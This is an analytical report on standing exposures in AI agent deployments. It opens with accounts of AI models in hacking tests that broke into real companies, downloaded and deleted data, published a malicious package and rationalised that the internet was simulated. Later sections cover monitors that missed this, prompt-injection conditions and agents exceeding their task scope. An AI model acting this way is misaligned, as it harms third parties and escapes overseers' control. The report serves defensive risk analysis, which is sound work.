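In Anthropic's and Google's tests, several models each had a hacking task, an unintended route to the internet and real systems within reach. The table shows what they did.

| Model | What it did outside the test | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had been unable to abandon its task; Anthropic has studied this case less closely |
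| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Identified the company as real in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated and continued |
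| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into systems near its assigned target on the network | Tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped when it later identified a real company |
| Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | Stopped each time, according to Google |

To find out how much of this was chance, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts, sometimes with changes, and let the model continue from there. When it replayed the moment at which the internal research model had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The original run, which ended fairly well, had made the model's normal behaviour look better than it was.

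Small changes to the set-up also had large effects. The internal model could not complete its task because its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and in every replay it gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The open connection was therefore dangerous partly because the model had no acceptable way to stop, which a scan of network settings would not detect. Raftari makes a similar point about OpenAI's tests, where agents with very difficult tasks needed a way to report that they were stuck.

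Mythos 5 was harder to deter. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, the copies classified 79 per cent as evidence of real systems. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

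In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results reflect behaviour on the real internet. Still, a company could greatly change the chance of harm by replacing one model with another, even if it left every permission unchanged. The rule of three requires similar trials, so the company could not apply it to the new model using the old model's clean log.

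These experiments also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the prompts had wrongly ruled out internet access. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Acting on only one explanation would have left part of the danger in place. Closing the connection would not make Mythos 5 less reckless the next time it had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access and it again took unauthorised actions. Switching to a newer model would reduce the danger of an open connection but not remove it.

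Anthropic's reports, however, did not attribute the problems to one component alone. Even the July report discussed the misconfiguration, the misleading prompt, the missing safeguards and the lack of monitoring. As supporters of fuller incident reporting argue, a careful investigation can describe a dangerous combination. This one took about six weeks and many experiments, and few organisations could do as much for every incident.

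### What the monitoring missed

The incidents in Anthropic's tests do not fit neatly into any of the three ways incident reports miss exposures. Real companies suffered intrusions that most definitions would count as incidents. Nobody reported them at the time because nobody responsible for the tests had noticed. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person or a program had time to intervene.

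An automated system at PyPI, the public repository where Mythos 5 published its malicious package, removed the package within about an hour. The removal limited the damage but did not lead Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection. PyPI's software had detected the package but had no information about the test environment that produced it.

Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the incidents. A tool that reviews transcripts afterwards caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written claims that it was in a simulation led the tool to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

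That failure matters most for an organisation that relies on AI to find incidents in its logs. If the agent is mistaken about its situation, the monitor can repeat the mistake. A check of the network would not depend on what the model wrote. The tests also used known cases, with the benefit of hindsight, so they give little indication of how often the tools would miss an unfamiliar kind of incident.

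### Would an exposure record have found the problem sooner?

The strongest evidence for recording exposures separately is that the danger lasted longer than any one run. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, and the company did not stop its tests until late July. If the faulty set-up was in use throughout that period, there were about six months in which to find and fix it.

A simple way to do the check of internet routes that Anthropic named in hindsight is to have a machine that is supposed to be offline try to contact an outside address. That would have found the problem in the exercise with Opus 4.7, where the model's own environment was directly connected to the internet. It might have missed the problem in the internal research model's exercise, where the model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. The tester would have had to check those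 machines too, since checking only the model's own machine would have been another case of examining one component and missing the combination.

A register of exposures would not have carried out these checks. At most, it could have encouraged testing, for example if Anthropic had required its suppliers to prove that each environment was isolated before a run. Existing configuration management could have imposed the same requirement.

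OpenAI prompted the search by disclosing an incident with a different technical cause, and within three days Anthropic had found three incidents in its own tests. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July. This is how supporters of incident reporting say the system should work. But the warning came only after Hugging Face and at least four other organisations had suffered intrusions.

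Incident reports and exposure records could have worked better together. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident, an ordinary incident report might have led it to the faulty environment before the attacks in April and later. To prevent those attacks, somebody would then have had to check Irregular's other environments, including those it ran for other companies. Salomon and colleagues want an exposure record to organise that work. The case supports their argument about what should happen after an exposure is discovered more strongly than it supports any claim that records help to discover one.

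### Reporting thresholds and systematic gaps

Google's case shows that what the public learns about incidents can depend on what a company decides to report. Anthropic published its incidents within days of finding them. Google had contacted the affected organisations privately, but it confirmed its incidents publicly on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had learned of them. Irregular says it had told the relevant companies in late July.

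Accounts differ on why Google did not make the episode public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), a summary of press reports, Google called it "mistaken identity" and did not regard it as misalignment. Raftari, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Google judged that the companies had suffered no damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. On either account, Google kept the event out of public view because of its outcome or the model's motives, even though the route to the internet was the same whether or not the model stopped. A lower threshold for disclosure would have solved this problem without a new kind of record.

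The same is true of most authorised or harmless events. If an organisation defined incidents to include any consequential action outside an agent's mandate, its reports would cover Anthropic's examples of deleted emails and inferred salaries. There would be more reports to read, so the organisation would have to set the threshold according to how much review work it was willing to do. When investigators blame a single component, the problem is the quality of the investigation, which better templates and more time would improve.

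Incident reports systematically omit exposures that have not yet produced an event, however low the reporting threshold. Whether an exposure appears in a firm's reports depends on how often it causes an event and how much the firm uses the agent, but not on how bad the event would be. In 20,000 sessions, a fault that misfiles a document once in every 1,000 sessions would appear about 20 times, while one that deletes the customer database once in every 100,000 would probably not appear. Incident reports are therefore least likely to reveal exposures at small firms and those that rarely cause an event but could be disastrous. Sharing reports between firms reduces this problem for widely used products, but does little for a combination of components that exists in only one company.

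Nobody has measured how large the omission is. Researchers could do so by having a team look for standing exposures in a sample of deployed agents, then comparing its list with the organisations' incident reports over the following year. They would need to sort the exposures missing from the reports by why they were missing. There may have been no event, an event below the reporting threshold, an event that nobody noticed, or a report that named only one component. If most had produced events below the threshold, the obvious remedy would be to lower it. If most had produced no event, the case for looking for exposures directly would be much stronger.

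The two lists could also give a rough estimate of how many exposures both methods miss. Suppose the incident reports reveal 30 exposures and the direct search finds 40, with 12 on both lists. The search found 12 of the 30 known from incidents, or 40 per cent. If it finds the same share of all exposures, there are about 100, and about 42 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two methods find exposures independently, but both may be more likely to find the obvious ones. The true number would then be higher than the estimate.

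For the test incidents, the most useful missing figures are the date each environment first had an open connection, the number of runs in that environment, and the number of those runs in which a model used the connection. The date would show how long the exposure existed before any harm, and the other two figures would provide the denominator that 141,006 cannot. METR may be able to establish some of these figures for Anthropic, because their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Irregular would have to supply the figures for its other clients.

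## Can a dangerous combination be identified before anything goes wrong?

To fix an exposure before it causes an incident, an organisation has to find it by examining the configuration. Security researchers have searched computer networks for dangerous combinations in this way for more than twenty years. In 2002, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues published an automatic method for generating attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take from a system's present state to a harmful result. Salomon and colleagues cite that work as a precedent for considering an agent's settings in combination. The method works well for an agent if the analyst knows all its tools and credentials, but often nobody has that complete list.

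### Attack graphs

An intruder might use a faulty web server to get inside a company's network, find a password there and use it to open the payroll database. A review of any one machine would miss this route. Sheyner and colleagues looked for such routes with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. They gave it a description of a whole network and a condition that should always hold, such as "no outsider controls the database", and it found the sequences of steps that would break the condition. The method was slow for large networks because the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the network.

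MulVAL, which Xinming Ou and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses logic to avoid listing every state. It starts with facts, such as "outsiders can reach the web server" and "the web server runs a faulty program", and rules that describe the possible steps. For example, one rule might be that outsiders can run commands on a machine if they can reach it and it runs a program with a certain kind of flaw. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds each conclusion to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. If the harmful effect is on the final list, it is reachable, and the rules that led to it form the graph.

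This is fast because of the simplifying assumption that an attacker who gains an ability never loses it. The program then has to derive each fact only once, whatever order the steps come in.

### Three conditions and one harmful effect

The email assistant makes a small example. Three facts describe its configuration:

- U: untrusted mail from strangers enters the text that the model reads.
- P: the assistant can read its owner's private files.
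- S: the assistant can send mail to any address without approval.

Three rules describe the steps. If U holds, a stranger can influence what the assistant does. If a stranger can influence it and P holds, the stranger can make it read a private file. If the stranger can make it read a private file and S holds, the stranger can obtain the file. In short:

stranger obtains a file = U and P and S

Three yes-or-no conditions can occur in eight combinations, and the theft is possible in only one of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes how to remove each condition from a similar email agent:

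- Without U, the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, so the stranger's instruction never arrives.
- Without P, the agent works in a test environment with no sensitive data, so the stranger can influence it but there is nothing to steal.
- Without S, the agent can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, so the file stays inside.

Suppose the assistant can also open any web address, which is another way to pass data out. Call this fact W. The stranger can now obtain a file if U and P hold along with either S or W. Removing S alone no longer prevents the theft. The owner has to remove U, P, or both S and W. Sheyner and colleagues likewise used their graphs to find a small set of measures that would block every attack.

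The graph shows what can happen, not how likely it is. A filter that catches most malicious mail would make a theft less likely, but the analyst should still keep U in the graph. Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their methods as they went. They beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

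### The number of combinations

A person who tried to examine every combination by hand would soon run out of time. An agent with 40 components, counting each tool, credential and setting, has

40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs

40 × 39 × 38 / (3 × 2) = 9,880 triples

Checking every pair of 40 components at five minutes each would take 65 hours, and checking every triple would take about 823 hours, or more than 20 working weeks. Keeping up with changes is easier, because a forty-first component adds 40 pairs and 780 triples, and the reviewer does not need to recheck the earlier combinations.

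A logic tool follows only the steps its rules describe, so it doesn't go through the combinations one by one. But somebody has to write those rules. If nobody has realised that editing a calendar invitation can send a message, the rules will leave it out, and the tool will report that an agent without email cannot contact anyone.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Rules of thumb reduce the work because they sort components by what they make possible. To apply the lethal trifecta, a reviewer asks whether each of the 40 components gives access to private data, brings in untrusted content or can communicate with the outside world. That takes 120 short answers and a check of whether all three properties are present.

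A single component can have all three properties. Willison's example is a tool that connected agents to the code-hosting service GitHub. It could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes that contained the private material. A search for dangerous pairs and triples of components would have missed it. Willison also notes that suppliers promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the way private data could get out. A supplier can't do this for a user who combines tools from several companies.

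The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. Meta's Rule of Two is broader. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example through human approval. Because C includes making changes as well as sending messages, the rule covers an agent that a stranger could trick into deleting records.

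The table applies both rules to four hypothetical agents.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | More than two of Meta's properties | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' mail and private files, sends mail freely | Present | Yes | A stranger steals a file |
| Reads web pages and can delete live records, but cannot send anything out | Absent | Yes | A web page induces a deletion |
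| Reads only trusted text, can alter a live database | Absent | No | The agent deletes the wrong table by mistake |
| Reads web pages and posts publicly, with no sensitive access | Absent | No | The agent posts spam or false information |

The third agent closely resembles the developers' agents that deleted temporary tables. It also resembles one of Meta's examples of an agent that satisfies the rule, an internal coding agent that has access to production systems with few human approvals and whose developers filter out untrusted data. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A company that used the rule as its only test would therefore approve the kind of exposure that Salomon and colleagues most want to record.

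The fourth agent led to a small dispute. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B could change only things of little consequence. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule depends heavily on how well the reviewer judges which systems matter.

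Developers can also block known dangerous combinations while an agent runs. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes rules that prevent an agent from holding two hazardous kinds of authority at once. Its developers wrote the rules for a set of test environments, using the tool descriptions and users' tasks, and finalized them before running the tests. This shows that people can write such rules in advance for a known set of tools.

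### What agents add

A traditional attack graph begins with an inventory of machines and flaws, but an agent can acquire new means of access while it works. At PocketOS, a graph drawn that morning would have omitted the token the agent later found. An analyst can partly allow for this by starting from everything the agent's account can read, including any credentials, instead of from the list of approved tools.

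An agent can also start a process that has more authority than the agent itself. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent that runs in an isolated environment but can trigger a software-release pipeline. The pipeline runs elsewhere with production credentials, so the agent can affect live systems that it cannot reach directly. The graph needs a rule that an agent can do whatever a pipeline can do if the agent can both change what the pipeline runs and trigger it.

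Goel tested four kinds of risk with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each scenario ten times without defences. The agent acted outside its task in four runs when it needed only to read and write files but also had a shell, and in nine when a file contained malicious instructions. It did so in all ten runs when secrets were present in its environment, and in all ten when a pipeline script could send secrets out. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, because a true rate of 74 per cent would produce ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The results confirm that an agent can act outside its task in each of these ways, but they are weak evidence of how often one would do so in a real company, because Goel built the scenarios to bring out these risks.

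If one agent can delegate a task to another, the analyst also has to include what the second agent can do. *MasDrift* (2026) proposes a check that carries the original user's permissions along the chain of agents and, like Agent Baseline, never lets an agent widen them. If software enforces that rule, the analyst can leave out any effect that the original permissions exclude.

Memory that persists between sessions weakens Meta's limit of two properties per session. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday and save an instruction from it, then open private files in a new session on Tuesday. Each session satisfies the rule, but the saved instruction brings Monday's untrusted text into Tuesday's session. An analyst should treat memory that accepts untrusted text as an untrusted input to every later session that reads it.

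Permissions can also outlast their purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs to edit a second file for one part of a task. A fixed list of permitted files would let the agent edit that file for the whole run. The paper proposes a remedy similar to Agent Baseline's temporary permissions. Temporary access doesn't fit MulVAL's assumption that abilities are never lost. A graph that doesn't account for withdrawn permissions will include some routes that are never open in practice.

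Finally, an agent's choices vary. An analyst cannot predict which command it will use to delete a table, but doesn't need to if the graph's goal is the deletion itself. The cautious approach is to assume that the agent might take any step open to it. But an agent with a shell can run almost any program on the machine, so this assumption may produce a very long list of reachable effects. Staff then need the agent's mandate to decide which effects matter, and tests of its behaviour to decide which to look at first.

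### Testing how agents overstep

Qu and colleagues' study of agents that exceed the scope of harmless tasks includes a useful method for testing configurations in advance. They built each scenario from a graph of possible tool calls and added "traps", such as deleting the only copy of a password file. A program accepted a scenario only if some sequence of calls could reach every trap and an agent could also finish the task without triggering any. It then ran three scripted agents: cautious, moderate and overeager. The overeager script had to trigger every trap the cautious one did and at least one more, since otherwise the test couldn't be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

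During the real tests, Qu and colleagues logged the products' built-in file tools as well as shell commands, because shell logs alone would miss many edits. They ran about 7,500 tests on 15 pairings of product and model, and the agents overstepped in 10.8 per cent of runs on average. When they repeated the process for one pairing with two other sets of random choices, the rate stayed between 11.4 and 12.8 per cent. Results from the smaller hand-picked set were much less stable. The highest rate, 21.1 per cent, fell to 6.6 per cent in another version of the set, so it should carry little weight alone.

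A person also rechecked 50 of the results. The program had caught every violation the person found, but 24 per cent of the violations it reported were false alarms, all of one type. A more basic limit is that researchers must list the forbidden actions before the test, so an agent would pass even if it did something harmful that nobody had thought of.

Such tests can reveal harm in routine work that looks unremarkable in an inventory. In one of *SNARE*'s examples, all four pairings of agent and model leaked production credentials while migrating data, although they could have completed the job by referring to the stored credentials without exposing them. A company could run its own agents on similar tasks in a copy of its systems. It should keep the prompts as vague as those its staff normally write, since Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped less often when the prompts spelled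 out their permissions.

### Finding the least permission a task needs

Overseers could also work out the smallest set of permissions a task requires and check whether the agent has any others. If AI models could do this reliably, a company could check thousands of configurations cheaply.

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested this ability with 120 realistic tasks. For each task, a model was given the working environment and had to decide which files the agent should be able to read, change or run. People reviewed the answer key. Programs then checked whether the agent could complete the task with the model's chosen permissions, and whether an attack would succeed.

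The models often made both kinds of mistake at once, leaving out permissions the task needed and granting sensitive ones it didn't need. Extra reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, whether that was granting too much or granting so little that the task failed. A company therefore couldn't correct the errors just by telling a model to be stricter.

Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task to list every permission it might need, then check whether the task required each one and whether it was sensitive. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 per cent for models that tended to grant too few permissions, and made attacks less successful for every model they tested. The files and tasks in their tests were well defined, whereas a reviewer looking for standing exposures would also have to consider databases, email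 and credentials held elsewhere.

Training may also help. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an agent divided the analysis of satellite images and legal documents among helpers. The original model gave each helper a whole folder and three tools. The trained model gave each one only the files it needed and a single tool. It completed all five rounds of the task, while the original completed four. The researchers selected this one example, so it shows only that narrower access doesn't have to prevent agents from completing a task.

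Rerunning a task with fewer permissions gives more direct evidence of which ones it needs than a model's opinion does. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. It removes one permission at a time and marks that permission as unnecessary for the task if the result still passes its tests. However, two permissions may be substitutes for each other. Both would then be marked unnecessary, because the task succeeds when either one is removed, but it would fail if both were removed together.

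Because some permissions can substitute for others, a task may also have no single "least permission". To find a colleague's phone number, for instance, an agent might use either the staff directory or its owner's contacts. Each permission allows something the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that this happens for 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2 per cent of tasks on Google's. Risk scales don't necessarily settle the choice. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints (the separate operations a program can call) and another that reaches 11, so someone still has to decide which extra abilities the organisation would rather accept.

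### The authorization-execution gap

Even a minimal set of permissions can allow an action the user didn't want. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "authorization-execution gap" for the resulting difference between what a person means to authorise and what an agent does.

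In one example, a traveller named Alice asks an agent to book an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. The booking can differ from what she wanted for three reasons. Her instructions may be incomplete, since she hasn't said whether the limit includes fees. Outside content may redirect the agent, for example if a banner recommends business class and the agent treats that as Alice's preference. Or her conditions may get lost as agents pass the work along. One agent chooses an 8 a.m. departure, another picks an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. Each step looks acceptable, but Alice pays $263.

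Wu and colleagues propose five checks while the agent works:

- Before it plans anything, look for missing limits and exceptions in the instructions.
- When new text arrives, establish whether it comes from the user or merely from a web page, tool or other outside source.
- Before each action, confirm that it falls within what the user authorised.
- When the agent saves something to memory, keep a record of where it came from.
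- When work passes to another agent, check that the pieces still satisfy all the original conditions together.

They argue that no check at the start can replace these, because the banner and the fees appear only during the task. Their position paper reports no test of the checks. It assumes the user means well and the systems doing the checking are secure, and it excludes failures in which the agent simply plans badly.

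If Wu and colleagues are right, an advance review can find the lasting condition that allows Alice's overpayment, though it cannot predict that she will pay $263. The condition is that nothing compares the final charge with her limit before the booking service pays. A tester could discover this with an invented flight whose fees push the total over her budget. Salomon and colleagues make the same distinction. They use "gap" for what happens in one run of an agent and "exposure" for the state that makes the gap possible beforehand.

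Checks during a task are imperfect too. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's two-stage system for judging a coding agent's actions let through about nine of 52 selected overeager actions (17 per cent). Removing an unnecessary permission before the task begins gives the check fewer chances to fail.

### When a component changes

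An exposure may last for months while parts of the configuration change. A company might replace a credential every 30 days, update the model and add tools. If every change created a new exposure, the credential replacements alone would split a six-month exposure into six short ones, and staff could reset the recorded duration by issuing a new key. If exposures were identified only by their harmful effect, every agent that could delete production data would share one record.

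In Salomon and colleagues' field example, the exposure window lasts until either the disabled approvals or the production access changes. Taken literally, this means the window would end even if an administrator only replaced a production credential with an equally powerful one. Their closure requirement is more useful here because it concerns the harmful effect, regardless of which credential makes it possible.

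*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) deals with a similar problem over a much shorter time, between when an action is approved and when it takes effect. Its system ignores identifiers that software can regenerate without changing an agent's effective authority, but still requires a match on details that matter to security, including who is acting, for whom, with what authority and under which policy. For a record that lasts months, a similar approach could identify an exposure by its harmful effect, the systems or data affected, and the missing control. The table shows how this would work.

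| Change | Same exposure? | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new key replaces an equally powerful old one | Yes | Keep the record open and note the new key |
| A new model replaces the old one | Yes, if the effect is still reachable | Test again, because the likelihood of harm may have changed |
| A second agent receives the same access | Yes | Add the agent to the record |
| A tool creates another route to the same effect | Yes | Add the route to the closing test |
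| A broader key also allows payments | Yes for the old effect, no for payments | Open a linked record for payments |
| Access becomes read-only | No, if tests confirm that the effect is out of reach | Close the record |
| An update restores the old access a month later | Yes | Reopen the record and show the gap in the dates |

Some of these changes happen without anyone in the organisation choosing them. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which Claude Code asks for approval less often, the default for several of its subscription plans. A company that had relied on approval requests as its control would need to check its agents again. Comparing configuration files, as Dutta and Moharir's program does, could reveal such a change if the files record the setting, but staff would still have to work out whether an exposure had opened,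 closed or taken a different form.

### What a benchmark would have to show

No study described so far tests whether a person or program can identify standing exposures by examining a complete deployed configuration. To measure that, researchers would need a set of configurations they had already labelled as dangerous or acceptable.

The labels would have to take the mandate into account. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows why with 64 pairs of artificial cases. Within each pair, the task, the data and the proposed reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A method without access to the policy had to treat both cases in a pair the same way, so it got 64 of the 128 right, while one that used the policy got all 128 right. Likewise, two companies' agents with the same settings could need different labels if their mandates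 differed.

The collection should also include pairs that differ only in something the configuration file doesn't contain, such as an account's database rights. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents in businesses respect authorisation, uses this design. In 98 of its 100 task pairs, the agent starts with identical instructions, tools and messages, and only the records in the company's systems differ. A scanner that read only declared settings would have to produce the same result for both tasks in such a pair.

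Researchers can prove that an effect is reachable by producing it once in an isolated copy of the environment. Proving that an effect is unreachable is harder, because they may have missed a route. They could build the environments themselves and list every credential and connection, including a few in unexpected places, like PocketOS's token. The list would let them reliably label effects as reachable or unreachable, but the environments would be tidier than a real company's.

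A tool can score well on such a collection and still raise mostly false alarms in a real company, if dangerous configurations are rarer there. Suppose a tool flags 90 per cent of dangerous configurations and 5 per cent of safe ones. If half of 1,000 test configurations are dangerous, 450 of its 475 flags are right, or 95 per cent. If only 20 of a company's 1,000 configurations are dangerous, the tool finds 18 of them and raises 49 false alarms, so only 27 per cent of its flags are right. The benchmark should therefore report false alarms for a realistic mix of safe and dangerous configurations.

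The tool would also have to beat cheaper methods on the same cases, such as a scan of individual settings and a checklist based on the Rule of Two. The most informative cases would be dangerous combinations in which every component passes its own check, and equally powerful agents that have an effective control. If the tool did no better than the checklist on those cases, an organisation could use the checklist and spend the money saved on finding credentials nobody has listed.

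## Can the risk of a standing exposure be measured?

A search of a large company's agents could turn up hundreds of exposures, and staff would have to decide which to fix first. Security teams usually start with a score, but existing scores rate flaws in products, individual settings, or the likelihood of an attack on a known flaw. A standing exposure may involve none of these, and its risk also depends on how long it lasts and how much people use the agent.

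### Scores for flaws, settings and attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack would be, what access it requires and whether a user has to take part. The assessor also rates the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system and of others connected to it. The flaw in Claude Code's list of safe commands scored 7.1.

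The basic score is the same for everyone who runs the affected version, whether the machine holds a hobby project or a bank's credentials. An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances, but the score still describes a flaw that an attacker exploits. It therefore doesn't cover cases like the one in which the developers' agents deleted tables from a live database, which involved no product flaw or attacker.

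NIST's Common Configuration Scoring System, published in 2010, applies a similar method to settings. It would give one score to the developers' disabled approvals and another to their production credentials, and neither would reflect the combination. Adding the scores would not help, because a team with the two problems on different machines would get the same total as a team with both on one machine.

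The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes closer to measuring risk. It estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days, using data on past attacks. But it covers only flaws with a CVE identifier, which a private configuration doesn't have. The attack data come from many organisations that run the same products, whereas an agent's combination of tools and credentials may exist in only one company. EPSS also cannot predict an agent's own mistakes.

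### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These cover its autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of surrounding context, variability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, links to other agents and ability to modify itself. The calculation is then:

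uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working method is known and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false information in the database that a public-relations agent consults, and the agent leaks company data. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. With the default multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, and the final score is 8.9.

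This approach can help an organisation decide how to reduce a standing exposure. If a weakness scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS, most of the danger comes from how the organisation has deployed the agent. OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory in such cases, since a patch alone would make little difference.

The score is less useful for choosing between exposures. In eight of the ten worked examples, CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0. Seven of the eight are "Critical", and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent. The examples assume weak protection and cover serious risks, so a real company's scores would probably vary more. The formula also gives all ten factors equal weight, although OWASP identifies different factors as most important for different risks.

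Strong protection can lower a score by no more than a third. In one example, where an attacker uses an agent to infect internal systems, the score would fall from 9.9 to 6.6. OWASP chose this limit because it doubts that any protection can fully contain an agent's unpredictable behaviour, and it plans to revise the limit as organisations report how well their protections work. Salomon and colleagues, by contrast, treat a reliable block as removing an effect from the agent's authority altogether. A team that had put an effect completely out of reach would need to close the record, because the score would still be at least two-thirds of its unprotected value.

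AIVSS also does not account for duration, so an exposure would get the same score whether it lasted a day or a year. OWASP calls one of the AIVSS factors "persistence", but this refers to the agent's memory.

### How the nuclear regulator scores lasting conditions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored lasting dangers for decades. In 1978, a review group recommended that the NRC analyse events and faults that could lead to a serious accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island the following year, a second inquiry called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program.

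The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. If an event occurred that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the probability that damage to the reactor core would have followed. If equipment was faulty but no such event occurred, they estimate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage over the time it lasted. If both happened together, they do both calculations and use the higher result. In the email assistant's case, the first calculation would apply to the failed message in May, and the second to the months from March to August.

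A faulty condition counts as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. At 1 in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 it is "significant" and goes into reports to Congress. The same thresholds apply to events, except that some plants can have a higher minimum for counting an event as a precursor.

An emergency diesel generator at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee shows how much the duration matters. On 19 September 2023, operators began a 24-hour test of the generator, and it failed after about four and a half hours. In an emergency, it might have had to run for 24 hours. For the NRC's *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator '1B' During Testing* (2025), analysts counted back through the generator's test runs until the running time added up to 24 hours, which took them to 25 January. They concluded that for 246 days the generator could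 not have done its job, although it had passed seven two-hour tests in that time.

The NRC estimated that the fault added about 12 in a million to the probability of core damage at one of the plant's two reactors, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 35 in a million. The result would have fallen below the precursor threshold only if the fault had lasted less than 30 days. The plant's owner had not submitted an event report, so a program that relied only on such reports would have missed the case.

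Most of the precursors the NRC finds are lasting conditions. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors, two of them with preliminary results. Eight were faulty conditions that lasted between 92 days and a year. But events can account for more of the risk. Two losses of outside power contributed about 65 per cent of the total risk from the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and a register of lasting conditions alone would have left out both.

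### A combination ten times worse than the sum of its parts

The NRC's method can also measure the effect of several faults at once. In February 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten a cavity into the steel head of the reactor vessel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a stainless-steel lining held back the coolant. Later that year, the owner also found that debris could block the sump that supplies the emergency cooling pumps after a major leak, and that debris in the water could wreck the high-pressure pumps.

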